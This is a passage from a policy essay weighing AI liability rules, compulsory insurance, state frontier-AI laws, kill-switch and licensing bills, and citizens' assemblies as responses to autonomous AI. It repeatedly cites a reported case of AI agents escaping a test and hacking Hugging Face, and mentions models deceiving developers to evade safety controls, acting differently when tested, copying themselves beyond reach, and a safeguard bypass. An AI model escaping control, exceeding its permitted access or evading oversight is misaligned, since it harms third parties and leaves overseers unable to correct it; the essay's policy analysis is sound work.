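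The bill's application to past harms is more contentious. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier. That would help existing victims, but companies would probably challenge it as unfair because they could not have known the rules when they acted.

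The bill also fits accidents during testing poorly, because its main criteria apply to the product as it was when the developer sold or distributed it. After the break-ins, Hawley turned to a narrower bill on AI agents. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy have introduced legislation to make the developers and operators of agents liable for hacking incidents under both civil and criminal law. Before introducing it, Hawley said his plans would hold developers responsible for reckless design and users responsible for reckless deployment.

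A recklessness standard would add least in civil cases, because recklessness is harder to prove than negligence. It could matter more in criminal cases, where Veitch's argument is strongest, since the attack on Hugging Face may have involved no crime under existing law. Under an offence of reckless design, the court would examine what OpenAI did after its staff saw the warnings in May and June. But whether a new law covered OpenAI would depend on its wording. Roll Call reports that Hawley wanted criminal penalties for hacking to apply to companies or users that deploy an agent "to commit crimes". If prosecutors had to prove that purpose, the law would not cover OpenAI, which wanted its agents to pass a test.

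On 7 October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act as a discussion draft, according to Targeted News Service. Politicians circulate such drafts for comment before introducing a bill. The act would make it easier for third parties to sue a developer whose agents harm them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Third parties are people and companies with no contract with the developer, such as Hugging Face.

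The Trump America AI Act, a draft bill from March 2026, would give developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm and would override some state laws (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026).

Less liability also has organised support. The Fulcrum describes a federal policy framework under which developers would not be liable for other people's misuse of their tools, and Congress would avoid open-ended liability. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, told senators that existing law already does too little to deter malicious misuse. A complete exemption would leave a developer with little financial reason to stop its model from helping a criminal, but making developers pay for every misuse would be like making a knife maker pay for every stabbing. A reasonable middle course is to hold developers liable if they fail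 to take sensible precautions against foreseeable misuse.

So far, these American proposals do little to refute Veitch's claim that voters cannot control companies. They show that politicians from both parties want to make AI companies pay, but only an enacted law would show that politicians are able to do so.

### Treating advanced AI like dynamite

American law already imposes strict liability on some "abnormally dangerous" activities. A company that blasts rock with dynamite must pay for the damage even if it took every reasonable precaution, because some debris may still land where nobody expected it. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) argues that the law should treat the most capable AI models the same way because, by their developers' own account, the models are getting better at hacking and no safeguard is perfect. Porcaro adds that under strict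 liability, judges and juries would no longer have to work out from the latest research what a careful developer should have done.

This proposal addresses the first step of Veitch's argument, that companies use lawful means to build risky technology ahead of regulation. The blasting company has to pay when a rock goes through a neighbour's roof, even if it has a permit for everything it does. Under the same rule, a developer would have to pay for the harm its risks caused to strangers, even if taking those risks was legal.

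When deciding whether to impose strict liability, courts usually ask whether an activity creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and whether it is uncommon. AI does not clearly meet either requirement. Porcaro concedes that the doctrine traditionally covers injuries and property damage, not stolen data or lost money. And chatbots, like cars, are in common use, with hundreds of millions of users. But very few companies test agents that can break into other people's servers, so a legislature could apply strict liability to that activity alone.

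Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework with a similar boundary. It would cover companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. This would spare most small firms, at least until small models can do the same.

Ramakrishnan's objection, that strict liability can keep a product off the market even though its benefits to others exceed its risks, also applies here. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) lists harm to open-source AI among the warnings about strict liability. A company that runs its model on its own computers can watch for dangerous use and withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded the model, the company can do neither, and anyone can retrain the copies. A developer that had to pay for any harm those copies caused would be unlikely to release the model. Under the EU's rule, anyone who substantially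 modifies a product and supplies it becomes its manufacturer. This would make developers less reluctant to release models, but it would also leave some victims with a claim against a hobbyist.

Kahn also warns that strict liability might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer that had to pay for every mistake in a hospital might prefer to run the hospital's software itself, because it would then control how people used the model. This would concentrate power over AI.

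Strict liability also does nothing for a victim who cannot find out whose agent did the damage.

### The judgment-proof problem

No rule can make a company pay money it doesn't have. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2026) cites the economist Steven Shavell's point that companies will disregard any liability beyond their assets. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages it owes. The paper's main concern is start-ups that give legal advice by AI, because a start-up with little money can serve thousands of customers and make the same mistake with all of them.

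Established AI companies can run out of money too. In October 2026 Kahn reported that Character.AI, whose chatbots Sewell Setzer had talked to, had filed for bankruptcy.

A very large company can also be judgment-proof if the potential harm is large enough. Suppose a developer is worth $50 billion and its work creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that does $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion:

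0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

But the developer can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected liability is only $50 million:

0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million

A precaution that removed the risk for $200 million would be an excellent bargain for society, but the developer would lose $150 million by buying it, even under the strictest liability. Its managers might buy it anyway to avoid causing a disaster, but they would have too little financial reason to do so under the law.

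### Extra damages for smaller accidents

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way to close this gap in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A court cannot collect $1 trillion from a company after a catastrophe, but there may be smaller accidents with the same cause that leave the company solvent. Weil would have courts add damages in those cases for the risk of catastrophe the company had taken. The break-in at Hugging Face is a plausible example. It did limited damage, but agents that escape a test and hack other companies could do far worse.

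In the example above, the gap between expected harm and expected liability is $950 million. If there is a 2% chance of a smaller accident, the added damages would have to be $47.5 billion each time:

$950 million ÷ 0.02 = $47.5 billion

The developer could just about pay this if the ordinary damages for the accident were at most $2.5 billion. Its expected liability for the risk of catastrophe would then be $1 billion, equal to the expected harm, so it would have good reason to spend $200 million on the precaution.

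The result is very sensitive to the figures:

| Chance of the $1 trillion catastrophe | Chance of a smaller accident | Added damages for each smaller accident |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 20% | $4.75 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | $47.5 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | $95 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | $4.75 billion |

For this developer and this catastrophe, the method closes the whole gap only if the smaller accident has at least a 1.9% chance. At 1%, the developer cannot pay, so part of the gap remains. The method works better the more warning a catastrophe gives.

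Nobody can calculate these probabilities with much confidence. If one expert put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 10,000, a jury would have to choose between bankrupting the company and taking less than a tenth of its value. American constitutional law is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the victim's compensation will rarely be acceptable. If a smaller accident did $100 million in harm, punitive damages of $47.5 billion would be 475 times the compensation. Weil's scheme would therefore probably require legislation, which companies would challenge.

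The prospect of billions in damages would have given Hugging Face a strong reason to sue, which might have led to a public trial. But it would also have strongly encouraged OpenAI not to disclose that the agents were its own. Extra damages would work much better alongside a legal duty to report accidents, with heavy penalties for hiding them.

A developer might also prevent the smaller accidents without reducing the larger danger. It could, for example, train its agents not to attack well-known companies that would notice, without fixing the weaknesses that let the agents escape. Courts would then see fewer accidents and wrongly conclude that the agents had become safer.

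### Compulsory insurance

Governments could instead require AI companies to insure against the harm they might do, as most countries require of drivers. This addresses the problem of limited liability, which Veitch's fourth step relies on, because the insurer can pay after the company's own money has run out.

Insurance can also make a company more careful. The start-up in the earlier example has $100 million and could save money by skipping a $2 million check on its hospital agent. If the law made it strictly liable and required it to insure against the full $500 million loss, a fair premium would equal the expected harm, ignoring the insurer's costs and profit. That would be $5 million without the check and $1 million with it, so spending $2 million on the check would save the start-up $4 million on its premium.

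This works only if the insurer can tell whether the start-up has added the check and how much it helps. Amir and colleagues suggest that insurers monitor how AI systems perform and adjust premiums. They also want insurers to pay victims under set rules, without a lawsuit. That would help people with small claims, although an insurer could pay them quickly without explaining what went wrong.

Many insurers would rather not cover AI. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from some policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurers can cover thousands of shops against fire because the shops are unlikely to burn down on the same night.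 But if thousands of businesses use the same model, one flaw could make them all claim at once.

Other insurers see AI as a new market. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 underwriters at Lloyd's of London began to cover losses from faulty chatbots through a company called Armilla. Tran (2026) explains in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that such risks suit private insurers because it is fairly easy to identify the victims and measure their losses. But the sums insured are much smaller than a catastrophe would require. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower.

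Cover on this scale would barely change the $50 billion developer's position. If the law required it to buy $10 billion of cover, its assets and insurance would total $60 billion. The expected payment for a $1 trillion catastrophe would rise from $50 million to $60 million, still far below the expected harm of $1 billion. No insurer could cover the full $1 trillion, so requiring that much would in effect ban the work. A much lower requirement might have the same effect on smaller firms, because an insurer may refuse to cover a company whose safety record it cannot judge.

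Insurance can do more for victims who cannot find anyone to sue. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau pays people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers, and every motor insurer contributes to the cost. A similar fund, financed by a levy on AI developers, could compensate the victims of an agent whose operator was anonymous or dead. For compensation, this is the most practical answer to the ownerless agents Veitch describes, but it would not stop an agent or deter whoever released it.

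### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power raised the same problem in the 1950s. American companies would not build reactors because insurers could not cover the worst accidents. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required operators to buy private insurance and promised government money for losses beyond that coverage, up to a fixed limit on total liability.

Operators now provide most of the money. Each site must have $500 million in private insurance. If an accident costs more than this, the operators of all the country's large reactors must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, for a total of about $16 billion available. Their liability ends there, and Congress would decide how to handle further losses. In a serious accident, operators give up several legal defences, so victims do not have to prove negligence. After the accident at Three Mile Island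 in 1979, the insurers paid about $71 million.

A shared fund gives companies a reason to watch each other, since each must pay for the others' accidents. Nuclear operators set up their own inspection body within a year of Three Mile Island. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta might watch each other's test environments more closely if they all had to pay the next time a model escaped from one.

The sums would still be too small for a catastrophe. If five AI developers each promised $10 billion, the fund would cover 5% of $1 trillion in damage. A limit on liability would also weaken the incentive to be careful, which Weil wants to strengthen. Removing the limit doesn't solve the problem either. Japan made nuclear operators liable without any limit, but after the Fukushima disaster of 2011 the operator, Tepco, could not pay and the government had to rescue it. By 2023 the official estimate of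 the total cost was more than 23 trillion yen, well over $100 billion.

Tran asks why taxpayers should underwrite the risks of private AI companies, since AI does not clearly serve the public as vaccines or clean energy do. A badly designed insurance scheme would also commit governments in advance to the rescues that Veitch expects. But a government that acts as the insurer of last resort could at least charge a premium and require inspections, which it cannot do after an unplanned rescue.

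### Harm that lawsuits cannot reach

Some harms are spread so thinly that no one would sue over them. If a shopping agent steered ten million customers towards slightly worse deals and cost each $3, the total loss would be $30 million, but no customer would hire a lawyer. A class action might work if the agent had treated them all alike and its terms of service allowed one. The AI LEAD Act would also let attorneys general sue on people's behalf, and would bar terms that waive customers' rights.

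Other harms are visible only in statistics. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 teenagers would develop an eating disorder anyway, and a chatbot raised this to 12 among its users. The chatbot would have caused one in six of these cases, but no patient could show that hers was one of them. The EU's presumptions would not help, because the chatbot would still be unlikely to have caused any given patient's disorder. Courts could make the company pay each patient a sixth of her loss, as some have done in similar cases involving drugs and industrial diseases. This would require good statistics, which AI companies often have but victims do not. If AI made people less willing to believe genuine photographs, everyone would lose something, but probably nobody would have a legal claim.

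At the other extreme, a catastrophe could leave no company able to pay and no court able to hear the case. Tran warns that some AI accidents could exceed any single state's capacity to respond. Only incentives that take effect beforehand, such as insurance premiums or Weil's added damages, can help. Both depend on someone putting a reasonable price on a risk that has never materialised.

For this reason, liability is a poor substitute for regulation, although some politicians and investors present it as one. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, strongly supports making AI companies pay but objects to using liability as an argument against regulation. The nuclear precedent supports his view, since the United States never relied on the Price-Anderson Act alone to keep reactors safe. Operators also need a licence, and inspectors can order them to shut a reactor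 down before anyone has been hurt.

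## Which changes to political oversight would help?

No American statute requires AI developers to hold a licence, as nuclear operators must, or lets inspectors halt a dangerous test. Several states have passed milder laws, and members of Congress have proposed stronger ones. Most of these measures meet part of Bovens's test for accountability, by making companies explain themselves, letting outsiders question them, or threatening consequences.

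### Making developers explain themselves

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The main duties in both fall on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a scale that only very large models reach. These developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce the risk of a catastrophe. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of its catastrophic risks.

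| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Describes the developer's approach | Describes its measures in detail |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Body that receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Compulsory outside audits | None | None |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

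Both states set a shorter deadline if lives are in immediate danger, and California also protects employees who report risks. New York has already opened registration for developers, according to The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. The audits begin in 2028.

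A published framework lets courts, journalists and employees compare a company's conduct with its commitments. But each company writes its own framework, so it can commit to very little. The original RAISE Act would also have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Hochul and the legislature dropped this ban in negotiations. The final law makes developers describe their precautions but doesn't require those precautions to be adequate.

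The duty to report incidents has a large gap. In New York, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls, but only outside a test, and only if the deception makes a catastrophe more likely. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody when they attacked Hugging Face, and they had escaped from a test. California's law did not require a report, and New York's might not have either. Legislators could close the gap by requiring a report whenever a model enters somebody else's computers without permission.

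Some evidence from a related field suggests that such duties help. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, found that American state laws requiring companies to tell people when their data has been stolen reduced identity theft from these breaches by about 6% on average. However, people who receive such a warning can cancel a bank card, and they can do much less when they hear that an AI model has escaped.

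### Letting outsiders ask questions

METR has seen far more of Anthropic's evidence than the public has, but only because the company invited it to. Compulsory audits would give auditors access without an invitation. The federal government is moving faster than Illinois on audits. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given the leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

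A company that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan studied this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to pay private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but 59% did. In an experiment with 473 plants, the researchers and the state regulator changed the system for about half of them. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors became much more honest, and their factories polluted less.

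This is good evidence that governments should choose and pay AI auditors themselves, perhaps with money from a levy on developers. It doesn't show whether auditors know what to measure. There are standard instruments for measuring smoke, but METR, one of the most experienced groups in the field, doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk from its models.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield would go further and let private companies do much of the regulating. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), she and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that the government decide what results it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI developer would have to hire a licensed regulator, and the regulators would compete for developers' business.

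A health ministry might set a maximum rate of dangerous dosing errors for hospital software. One private regulator might monitor every dose in real time, while another tested the software on old patient records before approving it. Developers would pick whichever regulator they found cheaper or less of a nuisance. The ministry would withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients made too many errors. It would have to count the errors but wouldn't need staff who could find flaws in a model, which would help governments that cannot match the salaries AI companies pay.

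The private regulators would depend on developers for their income, so they could come to serve the companies they are supposed to control, a risk known as capture. If there were only five large developers, a regulator that offended one of them could lose a fifth of its possible customers. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks paid rating agencies to grade their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top grades to many that later collapsed.

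The threat of losing a licence should discourage this if the government can see when a regulator has failed. Dosing errors are common enough to count, but catastrophes are not. Suppose the government wants each developer's annual chance of causing a catastrophe to stay below 0.1%, and a lax regulator lets it rise to 1% for each of its five clients. The chance that ten years pass without a catastrophe is still about 61%:

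0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

The government would therefore probably renew the licence of a regulator that was allowing ten times the permitted risk.

No government seems to have adopted the full scheme for AI. A 2025 California bill would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. It did not become law that year.

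### Power to block a release

In September 2026 the Republican senators John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz were negotiating a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar that would let the federal government stop the release of an unsafe AI model. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. A company could challenge a blocking order in federal court. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) adds that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test its products.

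In principle, this draft meets Bovens's test better than any of the state laws, because the same department could demand an explanation, question the company and impose a consequence. But the senators had published no text, and it was unclear what would count as reasonable. The draft would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks, so California could not have acted on those risks if a commerce secretary chose to do nothing.

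The talks soon stalled. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz and Klobuchar said there would be no committee action before the November election. President Trump had already said that the government's existing powers were adequate, and Rozen took this as a sign that Trump would not sign a bill with new rules.

Three more proposals had appeared by early December: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act; the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican in the House; and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues consider the first two the strongest AI bills so far. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to organise tests of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would also require a licence for every release of an advanced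 model, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A statute would still make a difference, because a future president can drop an informal practice without asking Congress.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. That is a considerable change since July, when the original FRONTIER Act was meant to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. Congress has not passed any of the three bills.

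The US government can already take a model off the market. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the restrictions later that month. This is evidence that a government can act quickly against a leading developer, but not that blocking the models made anyone safer.

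Drug regulation offers better evidence on that point. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an official at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without more proof that it was safe. The drug caused severe birth defects in around 10,000 children, very few of them American. Congress tightened the rules in 1962, and Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues recall the recurring complaint that stricter reviews delayed useful medicines. An AI regulator could likewise approve a harmful model or delay a useful one. It would also have weaker evidence than a drug regulator, because a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

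A power to block releases would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came mainly from an unreleased prototype. A licence would have to cover training and internal testing to apply in such cases.

### Emergency shutdowns

A House bill deals more directly with models that have escaped. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), developers of the most powerful models would have to be able to shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. The federal cybersecurity agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered. The bill does not appear to have advanced since.

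A company without a working kill switch could be fined up to $2 million a day, and one that disobeyed a shutdown order up to $20 million a day. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so the larger fine could cost it more than a third of its revenue until it complied. That is a far more serious threat than New York's $1 million fine.

But an order to shut down a model is useful only if someone knows the model is out of control. OpenAI noticed the suspicious activity six days after the break-in had ended, so even a kill switch that worked perfectly might have made no difference to Hugging Face. The bill would therefore work best alongside compulsory monitoring and rapid reporting. It would also do little about a model that had copied itself to computers its developer did not control.

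A government could misuse both kinds of power. An administration that had punished Anthropic for seeking limits on military uses of its models might be tempted to claim there was an emergency at a company it disliked. The Senate draft includes a right to go to court, which is a sensible protection, although a company could lose months of sales before it won.

### Checking AI as a separate power

These bills treat AI as a dangerous product and try to control the companies that make it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues think this approach rests on a mistake. They say policymakers keep fitting AI into older categories, such as software, platforms or infrastructure. Each category fits AI in some ways but brings its own rules, and nobody is responsible for what those rules leave out. The EU's AI Act, for example, borrows heavily from product safety law, so it concentrates on the moment when a system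 reaches the market, after the developer has made the most important choices.

One proposal is to treat some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. Its claim is only that these systems now make important decisions and shape people's choices on a large scale, not that they are conscious or should be legal persons. It covers five kinds of power: economic, physical, authoritative, epistemic (over what people know) and narrative (over how people understand events). Policymakers would trace how AI shifts each of these between the four actors, then spread oversight across several bodies and levels of government to restore the balance.

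In the dosing case, such a map might show that the hospital's pharmacists had lost epistemic power to the software because they no longer calculated doses themselves. Ordinary safety rules might not reveal this loss if the software made few errors. The hospital could restore some of the pharmacists' power by having them calculate a sample of doses by hand and letting them overrule the software.

The comparison with the separation of powers is less convincing. James Madison, who helped write the American constitution, expected each branch of government to restrain the others because the people in it would want to protect their own authority. An AI system holds no office, and one that tried to protect its authority would be alarming. Most AI systems also remain under a company's control. Counting the system as a separate actor could help the company blame it, as Air Canada tried to do with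 its chatbot. No country has tried the four-actor model, so for now it is mainly useful for showing regulators where to look.

### A branch of government for control

*Beyond Individual Accountability* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2024) argues that holding individuals and companies to account is not enough, because it leaves experts and executives to decide where AI should be used at all. It distinguishes a weaker form of democratic control, which covers only the government's own AI, from a stronger form that also covers private systems.

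The weaker form would require the government to disclose every AI system it uses and get specific authority from the legislature for each one. A body independent of the executive would enforce these rules. Helsinki and Amsterdam already publish registers of their systems, but he finds that many entries lack even basic figures on accuracy or fairness.

Bogiatzis-Gibbons suggests that a separate oversight body for AI could suspend a government AI system or order changes to it. He takes this idea from Sun Yat-sen, the Chinese revolutionary leader, who wanted a separate branch of government to audit and discipline officials. Sun feared that a legislature would abuse the power to remove officials when a rival party held the presidency, and never use it when its own party did. Taiwan has such a branch, called the Control Yuan.

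That power would have been valuable in the Dutch childcare scandal, where the ombudsman recommended compensation in 2017 and the government carried on. But Taiwan's experience is mixed, because a formally independent body can still fail if politicians refuse to appoint its members. The president nominates the Control Yuan's members and the legislature must approve them. During a dispute with the president, the legislature refused to consider the nominees, leaving the Control Yuan without members from 2005 to 2008.

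Bogiatzis-Gibbons concedes that a new branch of government is too much to ask of most countries. He suggests instead an agency whose board members are appointed by the legislature and can be removed only for good cause. This would be difficult in the United States. The Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that officials appointed by Congress cannot enforce federal law, and it has since limited Congress's power to protect officials from dismissal by the president. It would be easier in countries with parliamentary systems, many of which already have auditors who report to parliament.

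### Citizens' assemblies

The stronger form of control would give ordinary people a say over private AI through citizens' assemblies, in which residents, often chosen by lot, hear evidence and make recommendations. A national assembly would decide the purposes for which AI is acceptable, and others would deal with particular fields. An assembly on care for the elderly, for example, might include older people, care workers, managers and relatives. Bogiatzis-Gibbons wants the assemblies' decisions to be binding, but would leave technical matters such as accuracy measures to specialists.

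An assembly could consider whether a technology should be banned, a question that courts rarely reach. For example, the parent who objects to artificial friends for children could ask the assembly to recommend a ban.

Citizens' assemblies have sometimes led to changes in the law. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended legalising abortion, a question that politicians had avoided for years, and two-thirds of voters agreed in a referendum in 2018. In France, 150 citizens produced 149 proposals on climate change in 2020. President Macron had promised to pass them on unfiltered, but his government weakened or dropped many of them. The difference suggests that an assembly needs a guaranteed next step, such as a referendum. AI companies would have a strong incentive to lobby an assembly's members and supply it with experts.

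Bogiatzis-Gibbons doubts that the public could usually control which AI systems people build, because many kinds require little more than coding skills and a laptop. This is true of a small program that ranks job applicants, but much less true of the most capable models, which require huge data centres, as he recognises when he says that training them favours a few large companies. A national decision not to build a certain kind of advanced model would therefore be easier to enforce than he implies.

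### International oversight

One country's decision doesn't bind other countries, whose models can still do harm within its borders. On 23 November 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on governments to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. No government has to act on this request.

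On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

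The alerts could still be useful. If developers routinely told each other about escapes, a company under attack by an unknown agent would learn much sooner whose agent it was. But careful companies are the most likely to send honest alerts, and the Paris Call has no inspectors to catch the others.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear sites to check that governments have not diverted material to weapons. Before 1991 they missed a secret Iraqi programme because they mainly inspected sites that Iraq had declared. The agency later obtained wider powers in countries that agreed to them. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb four years later. Inspection made secret programmes harder to run, but it could not stop a government that was willing to defy other countries.

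AI would be harder to inspect in one respect, because anyone can copy a trained model onto a few hard drives. But training a leading model still takes enormous numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which inspectors could look for. Such inspections would work less well if developers learned to train equally capable models with far less computing power.

### Veitch's "redundant paradigms"

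Veitch would probably count all of these reforms among the attempts to revive "redundant paradigms" that he criticises. He concludes that law, the state and politics lack the "technological, coercive, and imaginative capacity" to deal with autonomous AI, and he calls for a transformation in how people think about institutions.

Veitch does not describe an agency, court or procedure, or say who should create one. His criticism of the existing system could still be right, but without a specific design, nobody can test whether his alternative would work better than a licensing law or a citizens' assembly.

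His argument is also weaker against some reforms than others. He says AI becomes a-legal only at a late stage. Licences for training, inspections of data centres and audits of internal tests would all apply before then, so they could still work even if he is right about what happens later. His criticism applies much more strongly to a shutdown order for a model that has already escaped.

His political objection is stronger. Legislatures may never pass these measures, or may pass them in a form that the companies accept, as New York did. The stalled Senate talks support him. The three bills of December 2026 count somewhat against him because they are tougher than what came before, but they are still only proposals.

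### What would follow in practice?

One practical lesson from Veitch's argument is that institutions should not depend on AI so heavily that they cannot give it up. He warns that they are building it so deeply into ordinary life that it will become ever harder to withdraw. Bogiatzis-Gibbons cites a small example from Kentucky, which withdrew an automated fraud detection system that made many errors. The system had already reduced the skills of the state's social workers, and this damage remained. Governments could require hospitals and welfare offices to keep enough trained staff to work without AI. This would use up some of the savings that AI had promised, but it would make a threat to withdraw a system credible.

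Public ownership of AI companies would not be enough to control autonomous systems if Veitch is right that even authoritarian states, which can already command their companies, will fail to do so. It would deal with the profit motive and the lobbying, and his criticism of private property might also seem to support it.

His argument best supports the conclusion that nobody should build such systems. If no institution can restrain them afterwards and the harm may be irreversible, the only safe time to act is before they are built. He never says this outright, though others have. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all mental tasks) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. In September 2026 the leaders of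 some of the largest AI companies also called for slower development, according to Rozen.

A ban, however, needs legislators to pass it, inspectors to look for violations and courts to punish them. If these institutions are strong enough to stop Google from building a model, they are probably strong enough to make it obtain a licence first. Veitch could reasonably answer that a ban on very large training runs is easier to enforce, because an inspector only has to find out whether one is taking place. Before granting a licence, a regulator has to judge whether the resulting model will be safe, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

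Bans on other technologies have had mixed results. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of human embryos that became twin girls. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. But gene-edited babies offered governments little advantage over their rivals. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its own programme. The treaty had no inspectors to detect this. Governments that expect AI to make them richer and militarily stronger would have more reason to cheat than to cooperate, unless they could check on each other.

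A ban would also deprive people of whatever the forbidden systems might have done for medicine or science. It would have to define what it forbids, and a limit on computing power is fairly easy to check. But the agents that worry Veitch most are dangerous because they act without an owner, and a model small enough to fall under the limit might be able to do that. Banning new large models would also not remove the ones that people have already downloaded.
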